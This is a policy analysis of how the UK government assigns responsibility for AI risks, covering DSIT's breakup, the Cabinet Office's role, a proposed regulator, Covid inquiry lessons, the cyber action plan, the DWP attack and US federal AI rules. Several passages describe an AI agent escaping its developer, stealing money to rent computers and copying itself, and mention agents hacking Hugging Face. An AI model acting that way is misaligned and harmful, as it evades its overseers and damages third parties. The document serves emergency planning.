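The committee also criticised the government for not using the Critical Third Parties Regime, which lets regulators investigate outside companies that provide critical services to finance, such as cloud and AI providers, and enforce rules against them. The regime applies only to companies that the government has designated, and the government had designated none after more than a year, according to SCL's *Treasury Committee says AI in financial services risk harms*. MPs set a deadline of the end of 2026 for bringing critical AI firms into the regime, according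 to MLex.

The FCA replied that it had done extensive work to help firms use AI safely. *AI in financial services*, by the law firm HFW, also defended the regulators, noting that the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, had advised governments in 2024 to focus on outcomes and stay flexible. That is a fair argument against detailed rules for AI models, which would quickly go out of date, but a much weaker one against stress tests, which measure an outcome directly. Designation does not prescribe how the technology should work either. The Treasury's case suggests that naming a lead is necessary but not enough to make the lead act.

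The failure of a large cloud provider would also affect far more than banks. The government expects each department to handle the effects on its own sector, so the health department would deal with hospitals and the Treasury with payments. But no entry in the list covers cloud services themselves, although the 2026 National Risk Register now includes cyber attacks on data infrastructure.

### Loss of control with no single sector hit

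Suppose an AI agent escapes from a foreign company, steals money to rent computers and copies itself onto machines in universities, small firms and people's homes, but no bank or hospital stops working. The list is of little help, because an entry applies only if the emergency has a familiar cause, such as terrorism, or has disrupted a particular sector.

The Cabinet Office would resort to its rule for disputed cases and advise the Prime Minister on which department should lead. Under the guidance from about 2004, the head of the Civil Contingencies Secretariat chose the department. The current rule gives the choice more authority but might delay it. If the agent's copies doubled every six hours, there would be 16 times as many after a one-day delay (2⁴) and 256 times as many after two days (2⁸).

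More importantly, the rule only takes effect once an emergency has begun. By then, the lead department should have spent years assessing the risk, trying to prevent it and rehearsing a response. If no department knows it will lead, none has much reason to pay for that work.

The Cabinet Office could fix this by applying its usual test. It has been responsible for AI strategy and the AI Security Institute since July 2026, and it runs the government's central crisis team. It therefore has the main policy responsibility and much of the expertise, so it ought to designate itself. It may already be the lead in practice, because Narayan is developing plans there for AI agents that cause serious harm. The government could also have designated a department in secret, since the public list omits a few risks, but MPs can't question a minister about a designation they don't know exists.

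### Where DSIT's duties went

Burnham's reorganisation moved AI policy twice over in some press reports. Several described DSIT as merging into the business department, which would suggest that AI went there too. The Cabinet Office confirmed that it had taken on AI strategy itself, but it was less clear about other duties:

| Former DSIT duty | New home | How certain |
|---|---|---|
| AI strategy, public sector AI adoption, AI Security Institute | Cabinet Office | Announced |
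| Telecoms, online safety, Government Digital Service | DCMS | Announced |
| Science and innovation | Business department | Announced |
| Government cyber security | Probably DCMS | Inferred from related moves |
| AI regulation | Cabinet Office or business department | Sources disagree |
| Severe space weather | Unknown | Not in the fact sheet |
| AI risk register | Unknown | Not in the fact sheet |

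AI regulation matters most because the department responsible for it would normally prepare a law to control frontier AI. Verdict's *The fall of DSIT* placed AI regulation in the business department. In comments published by the Science Media Centre, Donna Phillips, who chairs the Royal Statistical Society's AI taskforce, also thought AI was moving there and worried that the change would slow work on regulation. But MLex's *UK shifts AI policy in departmental reorganization, scraps tech ministry* (2026) reported that AI policy was going to the Cabinet Office. Narayan also replied to Byrne's committee from the Cabinet Office in September, writing that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration" and enclosing a newspaper article he had written about its approach. The Cabinet Office probably leads, but the government should make this clear to companies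 that want to know who will regulate them.

Government cyber security has moved even more often. It went from the Cabinet Office to DSIT in June 2025, when Starmer (2025) announced in *Machinery of Government* that it would join the Government Digital Service. That service has since moved to DCMS, where the Cyber Minister also sits. If cyber security went with it, three departments have been responsible for it in under 14 months, and the attack on DWP came four months after the last move. There is no evidence that the moves made the attack easier, but a department that takes over needs time to learn the systems, and attacks can happen during that time.

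Ministers were slow to explain the details of DSIT's breakup. The day after the announcement, Byrne asked the business secretary for a full list of his new policy areas, teams, budgets and liabilities (Beyond the Vote, *Letter to the Secretary of State relating to recent changes*, 2026). On 3 August, Onwurah wrote to three departments (Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, *Correspondence from Chair to Cabinet Office*, 2026). She warned that departments might lack the capacity to give their new subjects enough attention (Civil Service World, *Abolishing DSIT risks 'overloading' other departments, committee chair warns*, 2026). Three days later, ministers still had not confirmed where DSIT's teams were going (Civil Service World, *Committee chair seeks answers on DSIT breakup*, 2026). Even the sponsor of the data protection regulator was initially unknown (Privacy Laws & Business,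 *DSIT scrapped and new AI minister appointed*).

In October, Onwurah was still asking who was responsible for digital transformation across government. Her committee had proposed a chief digital officer with the rank of permanent secretary, but the government did not engage with the idea, according to the Science and Technology Committee's *Government unable to say how much it spends on digital transformation*.

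Burnham told MPs that he "had to be persuaded" to give AI a minister in the Cabinet but was now extremely relieved that he had, according to LBC's *Burnham warns AI could cause ‘significant harm’ without new rules*. Phillips thought a minister at that level should help the government to coordinate, because AI affects many departments. In ITPro's *AI minister secures cabinet seat as DSIT merged with new business department*, Mark Boost, a technology executive, expected this to help break down barriers between departments but warned that any restructuring causes delays.

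Narayan's joint post makes his responsibilities harder to follow. In her September letter, Onwurah asked him about escaped AI agents and how Matt Clifford could chair ARIA, a government research agency, while taking a senior job at Anthropic. Escaped agents look like a matter for the Cabinet Office, but research funding is part of science policy, which the business department handles.

Two secretaries of state rank above him. The UK Government's *Ministerial Appointments* (2026) lists Louise Haigh as First Secretary and Minister for the Cabinet Office, and Jonathan Reynolds is Business Secretary. LBC's *Haigh warns of ‘huge risk’ from AI* reports that in September Haigh warned of "huge risks" to national security without the right guardrails, while Reynolds said that people should be neither complacent nor hyperbolic. The statements are compatible, but they leave it uncertain which minister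 would defend the government's record after a disaster.

The changes probably made loss of control easier to manage, because AI strategy, specialist testing and crisis coordination are now in one department, but they may have made attacks on public services harder to manage, because the government's cyber defences and its best AI testers are now in different departments.

### Four ways to divide the work

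A government could leave each harm with the department that knows the field, give AI to a single department, lead from the centre, or create a regulator to enforce limits that ministers set. The table shows who would do what about the three risks under each design:

| Design | Help with a weapon | Financial disruption | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Departments lead in their own fields | Home Office | Treasury | Nobody, until it disrupts a sector |
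| One AI department | AI department, advised by the Home Office | AI department, advised by the Treasury | AI department |
| The centre leads | Cabinet Office directs the Home Office | Cabinet Office directs the Treasury | Cabinet Office |
| A regulator enforces limits | Regulator can block the model; Home Office plans for an attack | Financial regulators keep their role; AI regulator checks the model | Regulator can stop risky tests; a department must still plan |

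### Leaving each harm to its own department

If AI only worsens familiar dangers, it makes sense for the departments that already manage those dangers to stay in charge. Home Office officials already know how terrorists obtain materials, and Treasury officials know which payments are most urgent. A new AI team would take years to learn either, and would still need to call those officials in an emergency. Departments also have legal powers and regulators in their own fields.

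A single model can be dangerous in several fields at once. Suppose a new model slightly increases the risk of a biological attack, a bank failure and a power cut. The three lead departments might each decide that the increase in their own field was tolerable, and nobody would add the increases up. They might also send the developer three sets of questions about the same tests. A shared set of tests from the AI Security Institute would reduce the duplication, but somebody would still have to judge the combined risk and take the lead on risks that fit no existing field.

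### One department for AI

With one AI department, a single secretary of state would answer for the whole subject. MPs would know whom to question, companies would know whom to call, and the government's AI spending would appear in one budget. A permanent team could also build expertise in many kinds of AI risk.

The UK came fairly close to this design with DSIT, which ran AI policy and the AI Security Institute between 2023 and 2026. But Narayan's January answer showed that DSIT had no say over the thresholds for weapons risks. A new AI department would have the same problem unless the Prime Minister took powers away from the Home Office and the Ministry of Defence, and both departments would have good reasons to object.

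DSIT also had a conflict of interest. In the same answer, Narayan described its job as promoting responsible AI innovation and uptake. A minister whose success depends on attracting AI companies may hesitate to delay one of their products. The conflict would be worse in the business department, which exists to help British firms grow. A separate safety department would avoid the conflict, but it would probably be small and would struggle to win arguments against the Treasury.

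### Leading from the centre

Only the Prime Minister can settle a dispute between two secretaries of state, and an AI emergency might not leave time for weeks of negotiation. The centre of government also has the crisis-response systems and, since July, the AI specialists. Burnham has moved further towards central leadership by promising to chair a new AI Cabinet committee.

The main objection is that the centre's attention depends on whatever else is happening. The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* quotes the Financial Times as saying that AI seemed "largely peripheral" for Burnham when he took office in July. By early December he had pledged to take personal charge. The article also quotes Tom Ough of UnHerd as arguing that it took the attack on DWP and the institute's letter to get Burnham "truly exercised". A war or a budget crisis could easily draw his attention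 away again, whereas a lead department has to maintain its plans even when nobody is interested in them.

The Cabinet Office would also be less useful as an independent reviewer. It can currently tell a lead department that its plan is poor, but if it wrote the plan itself, another body would have to check it. Its AI work includes speeding up the use of AI across the civil service, so it has taken on part of the conflict of interest that affected DSIT along with the work.

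The government could reduce both problems by limiting the Cabinet Office's role to leading on loss of control and deciding disputed thresholds. The Treasury could lead on bank failures and the Home Office on weapons attacks. An independent panel could review the Cabinet Office's own plan, much as outside experts already review the scores in the national risk assessment.

### A regulator with legal powers

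None of these departments can at present order a company to hold back a dangerous frontier model. In *Guardrails for growth*, published on 18 November 2026, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee therefore called for an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next parliamentary session and a new regulator, separate from the AI Security Institute. SCL described how the work would be divided:

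- Ministers would set the limits.
- The AI Security Institute would supply the technical evidence.
- The regulator would enforce the limits. It could require independent checks of safety claims, pause risky training and tests, delay or ban a release, and suspend a service.

This is the best of the four designs for the company that wants to release a model on Monday. Ministers would have set the limit in advance, the institute would check the model against it, and the regulator would tell the company whether it could release the model. The committee also wants companies to have a right to challenge decisions they think are wrong. It wants developers to report incidents and near misses, and models to be reassessed when their abilities, safeguards or uses change materially.

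A regulator separate from the institute would need enough experts to understand the evidence, and the government already struggles to hire them. But the separation protects the institute's research. Companies may be more open with scientists who cannot fine them, and the scientists have less reason to soften a finding to protect a company.

Other MPs and peers also want a regulator, though perhaps a different one. In September the Joint Committee on Human Rights recommended a single independent oversight body that could write codes of practice and impose sanctions, according to ITPro's *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law*. The body would also be the main contact for people with concerns about AI, and the proposed law would ban some uses of AI. A body that handles complaints about biased software needs different staff from one that tests whether a model can escape its developer's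 control. One regulator could do both, but the more urgent work might crowd out the rest.

The strongest objection is that most leading developers are based in the United States and China, as the business committee acknowledged. A British regulator could stop a company from selling a model in the UK, but it would have much less influence over tests in California. It could do even less once copies had spread of an open-weight model, which anybody can download. The new powers would not have prevented the OpenAI agents from hacking Hugging Face unless the UK had also reached an agreement with the United States.

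A regulator also cannot do the job of a lead department. It can order a company to switch off a model, but it cannot keep benefit payments going or decide which hospitals get help first. Ministers might create the regulator, announce that it was responsible for AI safety and then neglect their own plans.

### The government's response so far

The government does not appear to have published a formal reply to *Guardrails for growth*. It normally has two months to respond to a select committee, so a reply would be due by mid-January 2027. Burnham came closest to a reply when he gave evidence on 30 November. Byrne wrote afterwards that the Prime Minister had picked up many of the report's principles.

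The Prime Minister's Office said Burnham wants people to be able to step in when AI goes wrong, developers to report incidents quickly and independent experts to check their work. But he wants to achieve this through an international agreement during the UK's G20 presidency in 2027. In the meantime, he has asked companies to be transparent and offered them the institute's help with testing, and they can refuse both. The committee had warned that work on an international agreement must not delay safeguards at home. It also asked ministers to publish their G20 objectives within three months and name a minister responsible for each.

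The four designs can work together, and the UK probably needs parts of several. The Home Office and the Treasury should keep the risks they already understand. A regulator would give ministers' limits legal force, but passing the law and then recruiting staff would take time. The Cabinet Office could act much sooner, without a new law, by adding a 47th entry to its list for loss of control over an AI system. It could name itself as the lead for assessment, preparation and response, and assign recovery to whichever departments run the damaged services. MPs could ask to see the plan as soon as the entry was added.

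## Coordinating a risk too wide for one department

If the Cabinet Office named itself the lead on loss of control of AI, the health department would still have to keep hospitals open and the Treasury to keep payments moving. Somebody has to make sure that every department prepares and that their plans fit together. Nobody did this well enough before Covid-19, and the official inquiry into the pandemic has described the results in detail.

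### What the Covid-19 Inquiry found

In July 2024, Baroness Hallett, chair of the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, concluded in its first report that the UK had prepared for the wrong pandemic. Officials had relied on a single scenario, a flu pandemic, and had planned mainly to cope with the illness and deaths rather than to stop the disease from spreading. They had paid too little attention to how one emergency sets off others and to the people who would suffer most. They also had not linked the risk assessment closely enough to what the country could do.

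Hallett was just as critical of how the government had organised the work. Baroness Coussins, who chairs the House of Lords National Resilience Committee, has quoted the inquiry's description of the emergency planning structures as "labyrinthine in their complexity". The health department led on pandemics, but Covid-19 also closed schools, delayed court trials and stopped much of the economy. Health officials did not run schools, courts or the economy, and they could not order other departments to prepare for these disruptions.

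A whole-system emergency is a crisis that affects most departments and services at once. For these emergencies, Hallett recommended abolishing the lead department model and putting the Cabinet Office in charge of preparation. It would monitor other departments' readiness, help them fix problems, and report persistent problems to a Cabinet-level committee. Her recommendation did not apply to smaller emergencies, such as a regional flood, that one department can largely manage.

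### What the government kept and what it changed

Ministers replied in January 2025 and accepted part of this. They agreed that pandemics and national power cuts need firmer direction from the centre but kept the lead departments, as the UK government (2025) explained in an update that July. They argued that the department that works with a sector every day has the contacts, expertise and money, and that duplicating its work in the Cabinet Office would leave people unsure whom to deal with.

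That argument is good for electricity but less convincing for AI, because the AI Security Institute probably has the closest technical contact with frontier developers of any part of government, and it already belongs to the Cabinet Office.

Under the compromise, the Cabinet Office "co-leads" each whole-system risk. It and the lead department jointly sponsor the planning, and they co-chair boards for some of the most severe risks, which the government calls catastrophic. These boards examine each sector's plan in detail. They can take problems they can't solve to ministers on the National Security Council (Resilience), a committee that the previous Prime Minister set up in July 2024.

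The Cabinet Office has also written an internal plan for each catastrophic risk, with help from the lead department. Each plan gives the approximate point at which the Cabinet Office would take over the response, who would then do what, and what data they would need. Departments therefore no longer have to negotiate the handover during a crisis. But shared leadership makes it harder to know who is accountable for a bad plan. If a board approved a plan that later failed, the energy secretary and the Minister for the Cabinet Office could each point out that the other's officials had taken part in the decision.

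In *The Amber Book* (2025), its manual for managing crises, the UK government describes three tiers of response:

- Local responders, such as the fire service and councils, handle the emergency without central government.
- The lead department provides national leadership through its own crisis team.
- The Cabinet Office coordinates or leads the whole government through the Cabinet Office Briefing Rooms, or COBR.

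The manual's main principle is to take decisions at the lowest appropriate level. This suits a flood, which starts in a particular place, but the response to an AI agent spreading through rented computers might not involve the local level at all.

The manual also separates "rising tide" crises, which come with days, weeks or months of warning, from "rapid onset" crises, which come with little or none. An AI emergency could be both. The AI Security Institute's letter to Burnham is the kind of warning that should prompt planning and rehearsal, but the escape itself might take minutes. Officials who wait for a clearer signal could lose the months they had to prepare.

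Hallett also wanted an independent body, set up by law, to examine the country's preparedness. The government agreed that it needed more outside scrutiny, and the Cabinet Office is developing panels of technical experts from outside government to examine the plans for the highest-impact crises and recommend improvements. It ran a pilot in December 2025 but had not launched the full programme by July 2026. The panels could be very useful, although a body with its own legal powers would find it easier to publish criticism that ministers disliked.

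The government's missing guidance for lead departments is also about a year late, because ministers first promised it by the end of 2025.

### Who does what in a national power cut

The government illustrates the system with a national power outage. The same jobs would exist if an AI agent escaped and disrupted public services, though the last column is only an illustration:

| Job | National power outage | Escaped AI agent |
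|---|---|---|
| Fix the cause | Energy department, with the National Energy System Operator | Unclear; the developer and cloud companies have most of the controls |
| Keep each sector going | Every department, for its own sector | Every department, for its own sector |
| Coordinate and get decisions made | Cabinet Office | Cabinet Office |

The two cases differ mainly in who fixes the cause. The National Energy System Operator is a British public body whose engineers know the grid and have plans for restarting it, so the energy department knows whom to call. No equivalent body runs AI, so an official might have to persuade an American developer, two cloud companies and a university to act within the same hour, possibly without any legal power to make them.

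The shared leadership would also be hard to copy, because if the Cabinet Office led on loss of control, both co-chairs of the board would come from the same department. The government could invite a second department to co-chair. The Home Office is a reasonable candidate because its officials have long experience of fast-moving threats.

### Which of these arrangements cover AI

The manual applies to every kind of crisis, so the government could use COBR for an AI emergency tomorrow. The arrangements for preparing in advance are a different matter:

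| Arrangement | What the government has disclosed | Public sign that it covers AI |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risk board | Several exist; pandemics and power outages are its examples of whole-system risks | None found |
| Internal response plan | One for each catastrophic risk, unpublished | Plans for AI agents were in development in October 2026 |
| Independent panel | Pilot in December 2025 | None found |
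| National exercise | Pandemic in autumn 2025; home defence in 2027 | None found |

Ministers could have set up an AI board in secret, although they openly discuss preparations for pandemics and even for war.

The gaps probably have a common cause. The Cabinet Office plans its future panels around the whole-system risks in the National Security Risk Assessment, and officials prioritise exercises for risks whose impact scores have risen sharply in that assessment. The public version does not list AI as an acute risk in its own right. If the classified version doesn't either, AI has no impact score that could prompt an exercise, and officials can include it only as a complication in exercises about other risks.

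The Cabinet Office's July 2026 report on resilience fits this explanation. It discussed AI under longer-term challenges, alongside jobs, social trust and deepfakes, and said the government would "continue to explore" those challenges. The report listed eight situations that had needed a cross-government response over the previous year, including storms, terrorist attacks and a hantavirus outbreak. None was an AI incident, so officials have had little chance to learn from experience.

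Some general preparation would still help. The Cabinet Office has trained more than 4,500 civil servants in crisis management since 2023, and those who have practised running a COBR meeting will be better at running one about AI. An AI exercise could start much smaller than Exercise Pegasus, the pandemic rehearsal, which took three main days and involved the devolved governments, local responders and businesses. In one afternoon, officials could find out whether anyone has the right phone number at each cloud company, who can authorise disconnecting a benefits system at 2am, and whether the developer's staff would answer a call.

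The results would also have to come out faster, because a year-old report on AI would describe models that attackers had already replaced. The government allows up to 12 months to publish the findings of a large exercise, and it expects to publish the Pegasus report this winter, about a year after the exercise.

On 16 November 2026, the Lords National Resilience Committee criticised the UK's whole system of emergency planning. It found that existing plans were largely out of date, dealt with emergencies one at a time, and did not adequately cover crises that coincide or trigger one another (Raj, 2026, *UK underprepared for major crises, needs to overhaul approach, warns report*). Coussins gave the example of a cyber attack that causes a power cut, which stops transport and finally empties the shops. The committee included malicious AI activity among the threats that could be part of such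 a cascade, according to The National's *UK national emergency planning 'out of date, underfunded and untested'* (2026).

The peers want a Cabinet minister responsible only for resilience, and a chief resilience officer with the rank of permanent secretary. They argued that the present arrangements lack the necessary "seniority", as LBC's *UK 'seriously underprepared' for emergencies and threats* reported. For AI, the official might matter more than the minister, because several ministers can already claim responsibility for it and another could add to the confusion. A permanent secretary whose only job was to find and fix weak plans would do much of what Hallett wanted the Cabinet Office to do.

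### How the government divides up cyber risk

Cyber security is the closest working comparison, because it also affects every department and depends on specialists whom most departments don't have. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Government Cyber Action Plan* (January 2026) redesigned the government's approach. In it, ministers admitted that the old accountability structures had failed and that responsibilities were unclear at all levels. They also abandoned the target of making every government organisation resilient to known methods of attack by 2030.

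The new plan gives cyber risk an owner at each level:

| Level | Who is accountable | Example |
|---|---|---|
| One organisation | Its accounting officer, personally | A department's staff set up a database badly |
| A department's sector | The lead department for that sector | Many NHS trusts use weak passwords |
| All of government | The Government Technology Risk Owner | A hostile state attacks several departments |

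When a hospital trust discovers a flaw in its booking software, its chief executive has to deal with it. If other trusts use the same software, the health department has to make sure they deal with it too. If councils and job centres also use it, the flaw becomes a government-wide risk. The Government Cyber Unit, a central team with more than £210 million of funding, then manages it for the Technology Risk Owner.

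Accounting officers must also set a risk appetite, put someone who understands cyber security on the board, appoint senior officials to run security and technology, and pass serious risks upwards. An MP can check whether a permanent secretary has done each of these.

The Technology Risk Owner chairs the Technology Risk Group, which looks at all departments' risks together. The group advises the Civil Service Operations Board, which sets the government-wide risk appetite. It also takes on risks that exceed that appetite, and accounting officers have to explain themselves to it when they manage their own risks badly.

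Somebody has to assess departments' risks together because departments can share suppliers. Suppose 18 departments rely on the same supplier, and each accepts a 3% chance that the supplier's failure will stop one of its services for a day. The government as a whole then has a 3% chance of losing 18 services on the same day, and no single accounting officer is responsible for that combined risk.

The design has two obvious weaknesses. The permanent secretary who chairs the group has to challenge other permanent secretaries but cannot dismiss them. The Public Accounts Committee's *Uphill struggle ahead for Govt’s use of AI* reported in March 2025 that MPs already had serious concerns about whether DSIT had enough leverage to change other departments.

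The other, more basic weakness is that the plan makes DSIT's permanent secretary the Technology Risk Owner, and that post disappeared with the department six months later. If the Government Cyber Unit followed the Government Digital Service to DCMS, the permanent secretary there would be the natural successor. The government should publish which post now has the role, because the whole arrangement depends on that post.

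### What would transfer to AI

The plan already covers a small part of AI risk, since its examples of government-wide cyber risk include the dangers of widely adopting new technologies such as generative AI. If hundreds of public bodies installed the same AI assistant and attackers learned to manipulate it, the Technology Risk Owner would be responsible for the cyber risk. But nobody seems to have the same responsibility for the assistant's other faults, such as giving thousands of people the same wrong advice about their benefits.

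The government could extend the design to those faults fairly easily. Each accounting officer would be responsible for the risks of their department's AI tools, lead departments would oversee their sectors, and one named official would be responsible for the risks that many bodies share. That official would need an internal inventory of AI tools, which the government does not yet have. The cyber plan relies on an assurance scheme called GovAssure, which tests departments' defences against a common standard and has exposed widespread weaknesses. A similar scheme for AI would give the official better evidence than departments' own descriptions of their tools.

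The approach to suppliers would transfer especially well to AI. The Government Cyber Unit plans to deal with the largest suppliers on behalf of the whole government and to write security requirements into those partnerships. One department has little chance of getting an American AI company to give a month's notice before changing a model, but the government would have a much better chance if it acted as a single customer.

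Other parts would not transfer. An accounting officer can replace an old server but cannot repair a model owned by a company in California, so it would make little sense to hold that person accountable for the model's ability to help terrorists. The Technology Risk Group deals with the public sector's own technology, so it has no obvious role if an AI agent disrupts supermarkets rather than public services.

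Setting a risk appetite would be harder still, because ministers, not senior officials, should decide what chance of losing control over AI the country will accept. Officials can reasonably decide how many old systems the government will tolerate, since that is largely a question of management and money.

The cyber model is also unproven, and the government does not expect to finish building the first phase until spring 2027. Copying every detail for AI would be a mistake before anyone knows whether the Technology Risk Group can make a reluctant department spend money.

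### The Prime Minister's AI committee

Burnham announced the AI Cabinet committee to MPs on 30 November 2026. The Prime Minister's Office described the committee's purpose as "to unlock the opportunities of AI while managing it safely" and confirmed that he would chair it. The announcement did not list the members or their supporting officials, or specify how often the members will meet.

The AI Taskforce would be an obvious source of support for the committee. Burnham created it in July to put AI at "the very centre of government", according to the Cabinet Office's *AI to power change at the heart of government* (2026). But the government has not announced a link between the taskforce and the committee. Because the taskforce also promotes AI, the committee should hear directly from the AI Security Institute and the officials who run COBR.

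A Cabinet committee can make decisions that bind every minister, which no lead department can do. It could therefore end several of the disputes and omissions that have lasted for months, but other questions are beyond it:

| Question | Can the committee settle it? |
|---|---|
| Which department leads on loss of control? | Yes |
| How much help with a weapon is too much? | Yes, as government policy |
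| Should there be a national AI exercise? | Yes |
| Must a company hold back a dangerous model? | No, unless Parliament passes a law |
| Is a department's AI contract good value? | No; its accounting officer must still judge |
| Which systems should staff disconnect in the next ten minutes? | No; the department or COBR must decide |

The committee also has no legal powers. If it decided that regulators should inspect cloud companies, the Treasury would still have to use its own powers to designate those companies. Ministers would need a list of who had promised to do what, and somebody would have to follow up on those promises.

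The AI committee's relationship with the National Security Council (Resilience) also needs explaining, assuming the latter has survived the change of Prime Minister. A plan for responding to an escaped AI agent concerns both AI and resilience, so officials could send it to either committee. Ministers on each might then assume that those on the other had read it properly. The simplest answer would be for the AI committee to set AI policy and the resilience committee to approve the emergency plan, with the same official presenting the plan to both.

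The Prime Minister's time is limited, so the committee's first few decisions matter more than its title. It would close most of the gaps in the preparations if it began by naming the lead for loss of control, creating a risk board and setting a date for an exercise. Spending the first meetings on general discussions of AI's promise and danger would leave departments with another committee to send papers to and still no clear instructions.

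### The attack on the Department for Work and Pensions

The attack on DWP tested the government's cyber arrangements. Staff detected it on the night of Thursday 26 November (Pylas, 2026, *U.K.’s biggest-spending government department confirms it was hit by a cyberattack*). ITPro's *DWP cyber attack* reported that by the next morning people could not use important online services for pensions, Universal Credit and disability benefits. On Saturday the department confirmed that somebody had deliberately tried to get into its systems, and several services were still offline that day.

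These bodies acted, mostly in the roles that the January plan had given them:

| Body | What it did | Normal role |
|---|---|---|
| DWP | Took services offline, kept payments going and began investigating | Manages attacks on its own systems |
| Government Cyber Coordination Centre | Helped to investigate and restore services | Coordinates the response across government |
| National Cyber Security Centre | Helped to investigate and restore services | Gives technical advice and coordinates nationally significant incidents |
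| Prime Minister | Ordered an investigation and asked for two reviews | Directs the government |

LBC reported that Burnham told MPs the government had been "prepared for this scenario". The evidence so far mostly supports him, because DWP was clearly in charge, it knew whom to call, and pensioners got their money. The department also promised not to penalise claimants who missed appointments or could not update their details because of the attack, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears* (2026). That decision needed somebody who understood benefits, which supports the government's case for keeping lead departments.

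Trevor Dearing of the security company Illumio praised the quick shutdown but told ITPro that such precautions are often a sign of limited ability to contain an attack. If a department can't tell how far an attacker has got, it has to switch off healthy systems along with infected ones. Old technology makes this worse, and the January plan estimated that 28% of the government's technology is out of date. The response may have gone well partly because staff were willing to turn off services that could have kept running with better defences.

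The government has not identified the attackers or the AI tools, or explained how the attackers tried to get in. Officials had found no evidence of lost personal data by 30 November, but were still checking whether anyone had viewed or copied it. Burnham's statement about AI was an early judgement based on the speed and nature of the activity, not on a completed technical investigation.

Who should be responsible in future depends partly on the type of AI involved. According to IBTimes UK, the National Cyber Security Centre has seen a marked rise since September in attacks where AI models plan the steps, use ordinary hacking tools and adapt when something fails. The weaknesses they exploited were not new, but the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent. If the attack on DWP was like this, the existing cyber bodies are the right ones to handle it, and they mainly need more money and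 faster repairs.

If an agent were acting without human direction, somebody would also have to contact the developer, find any other copies and warn the owners of the computers where they were running. The January plan gives those jobs to nobody, and the attack did not test them. The attack also did not test large-scale coordination, since the Prime Minister's Office found no evidence that the attackers had targeted other departments. If the attack had also stopped tax collection and hospital bookings, the government would have needed COBR to decide which service to restore first.

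Burnham's investigation and two reviews could fill some of these gaps, but his office did not name the people leading them or set deadlines. DWP is also carrying out the review of lessons from its own attack. The January plan calls for departments to share such lessons with "radical transparency", and praises the Irish health service for publishing a full independent review after criminals crippled its systems in 2021. Burnham's announcement did not commit DWP to doing the same.

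## How other governments assign and record responsibility

Governments outside the UK also have to decide who is responsible for the risk of a department's own AI, and who is responsible for the risk that frontier AI poses to the country. The United States has detailed rules on the first question and, since September 2026, a much vaguer answer to the second.

Australia, Canada and the Netherlands have each taken a different approach. The details below on these three countries date from 2025 or earlier, so they need checking against the rules now in force.

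### The United States: who signs for an agency's AI

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the part of the White House that oversees how federal agencies are run, sets the rules for their use of AI. Its director issued the current ones in April 2025: Vought (2025), in *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*, divided the work as follows:

| Who | Main duties |
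|---|---|
| Head of the agency | Appoints the chief AI officer |
| Chief AI officer | Keeps the list of AI uses, tracks the riskiest ones and advises the head of the agency |
| AI governance board (large agencies) | Coordinates AI across the agency, with the deputy secretary in the chair |
| Independent reviewer | Checks the impact assessment, having had no part in developing the tool |
| Official who accepts the risk | Reads the reviewer's comments and signs the assessment |

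The signature matters most because it ties each high-impact use to one person. Vought wants that person to be at the lowest appropriate level and encourages agencies to choose someone accountable for the service's results. Such an official will probably understand the tool better than a deputy secretary would, but may find it harder to refuse one that the deputy secretary wants. The memo doesn't require agencies to publish the signature, so outsiders may never learn who accepted the risk.

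The chief AI officer has the same conflict of interest as several of the British bodies, because the job includes both promoting AI and making sure it is safe enough to use.

An AI use is "high-impact" if its output is a principal basis for a decision or action with a significant effect on people's rights or safety, or on certain other interests such as critical infrastructure. Vought lists 15 categories that agencies must presume to be high-impact, including medical diagnosis, identifying criminal suspects and deciding who gets a benefit. If an official thinks a tool in one of these categories doesn't meet the definition, they must explain why in writing.

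For a high-impact use, the agency must:

- test the tool before using it and assess its likely effects
- monitor it and train the staff who operate it
- provide human oversight and, where appropriate, a way to appeal
- let users and the public give feedback

If a tool doesn't meet these requirements, the agency has to stop using it. The chief AI officer can waive a requirement, but only in writing and for a specific tool. That officer can't delegate the decision, and must renew it every year and report it to OMB within 30 days. The agency also has to publish a summary. Small pilots are exempt if the chief AI officer certifies them.

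The American rules are stricter than the British ones in some ways and looser in others, as the letter-sorting tool from the earlier example shows. A US agency would list the tool in its inventory whatever its effect on the public, whereas the UK requires a transparency record only for certain tools. But the American testing and appeal rules might not apply to it, even though someone could lose money if it sent their appeal to the wrong team. A model that only chooses which team reads a letter is arguably not the principal basis for any decision.

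### What happened at the deadline

Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to bring their high-impact uses into line or switch them off. FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* describes what reporters found when they contacted 28 agencies:

| Agency | Response |
|---|---|
| Veterans Affairs | Reported on 90 high-impact uses in operation; retired four others or moved them back to development |
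| Labor | Said it had paused or ended every use that fell short |
| NASA | Said its one high-impact use had proper safeguards, but its inventory listed the independent review as unfinished |
| Energy | Changed two Microsoft Copilot tools from high-impact to not high-impact |
| Environmental Protection Agency | Reclassified a records system; its one remaining high-impact use did not yet meet every requirement |
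| Homeland Security, Justice, Health, Commerce and Transportation | Had posted no updated inventory |

The deadline had some effect, since Veterans Affairs withdrew tools it might otherwise have kept. The missing updates are more worrying because Homeland Security uses an app to identify people from photographs during law enforcement operations, one of the government's most sensitive uses of AI. The department was partially shut down at the time, but Darrell West of the Brookings Institution, a research body, told FedScoop that this did not excuse it from a deadline it had known about for a year.

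Reclassifying a tool takes much less work than fixing it. Some of the reclassifications may have been correct, because a general office assistant is rarely the principal basis for a decision. But the agency that would have to do the extra work also decides whether the definition applies.

The Small Business Administration (SBA), which backs loans to small firms, reported no high-impact uses of AI. In September its inspector general, an internal watchdog, concluded that the agency needed better classifications for such uses and an AI governance board, according to FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026). Vought had given large agencies 90 days to set up a board, so the SBA's was more than a year overdue.

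In federal hiring, whether AI counts as high-impact can depend on the words "principal basis". Vought's list includes screening people before they are hired. But FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026) reported that the government's personnel office advised agencies in August 2026 that AI which supports the evaluation of applicants is probably not high-impact. The two positions are compatible if a person really makes the decision. However, a manager who approves every score the AI produces, like the one in the British guide to hidden risks, would also appear to be making the decision.

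Vought partly anticipated this by stating that a use can be high-impact whether or not a human oversees it. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the previous administration's AI policies, would prefer to ask whether AI plays any part in the decision. Her test is easier to apply, but it would cover many more tools.

### What the American inventory can and can't show

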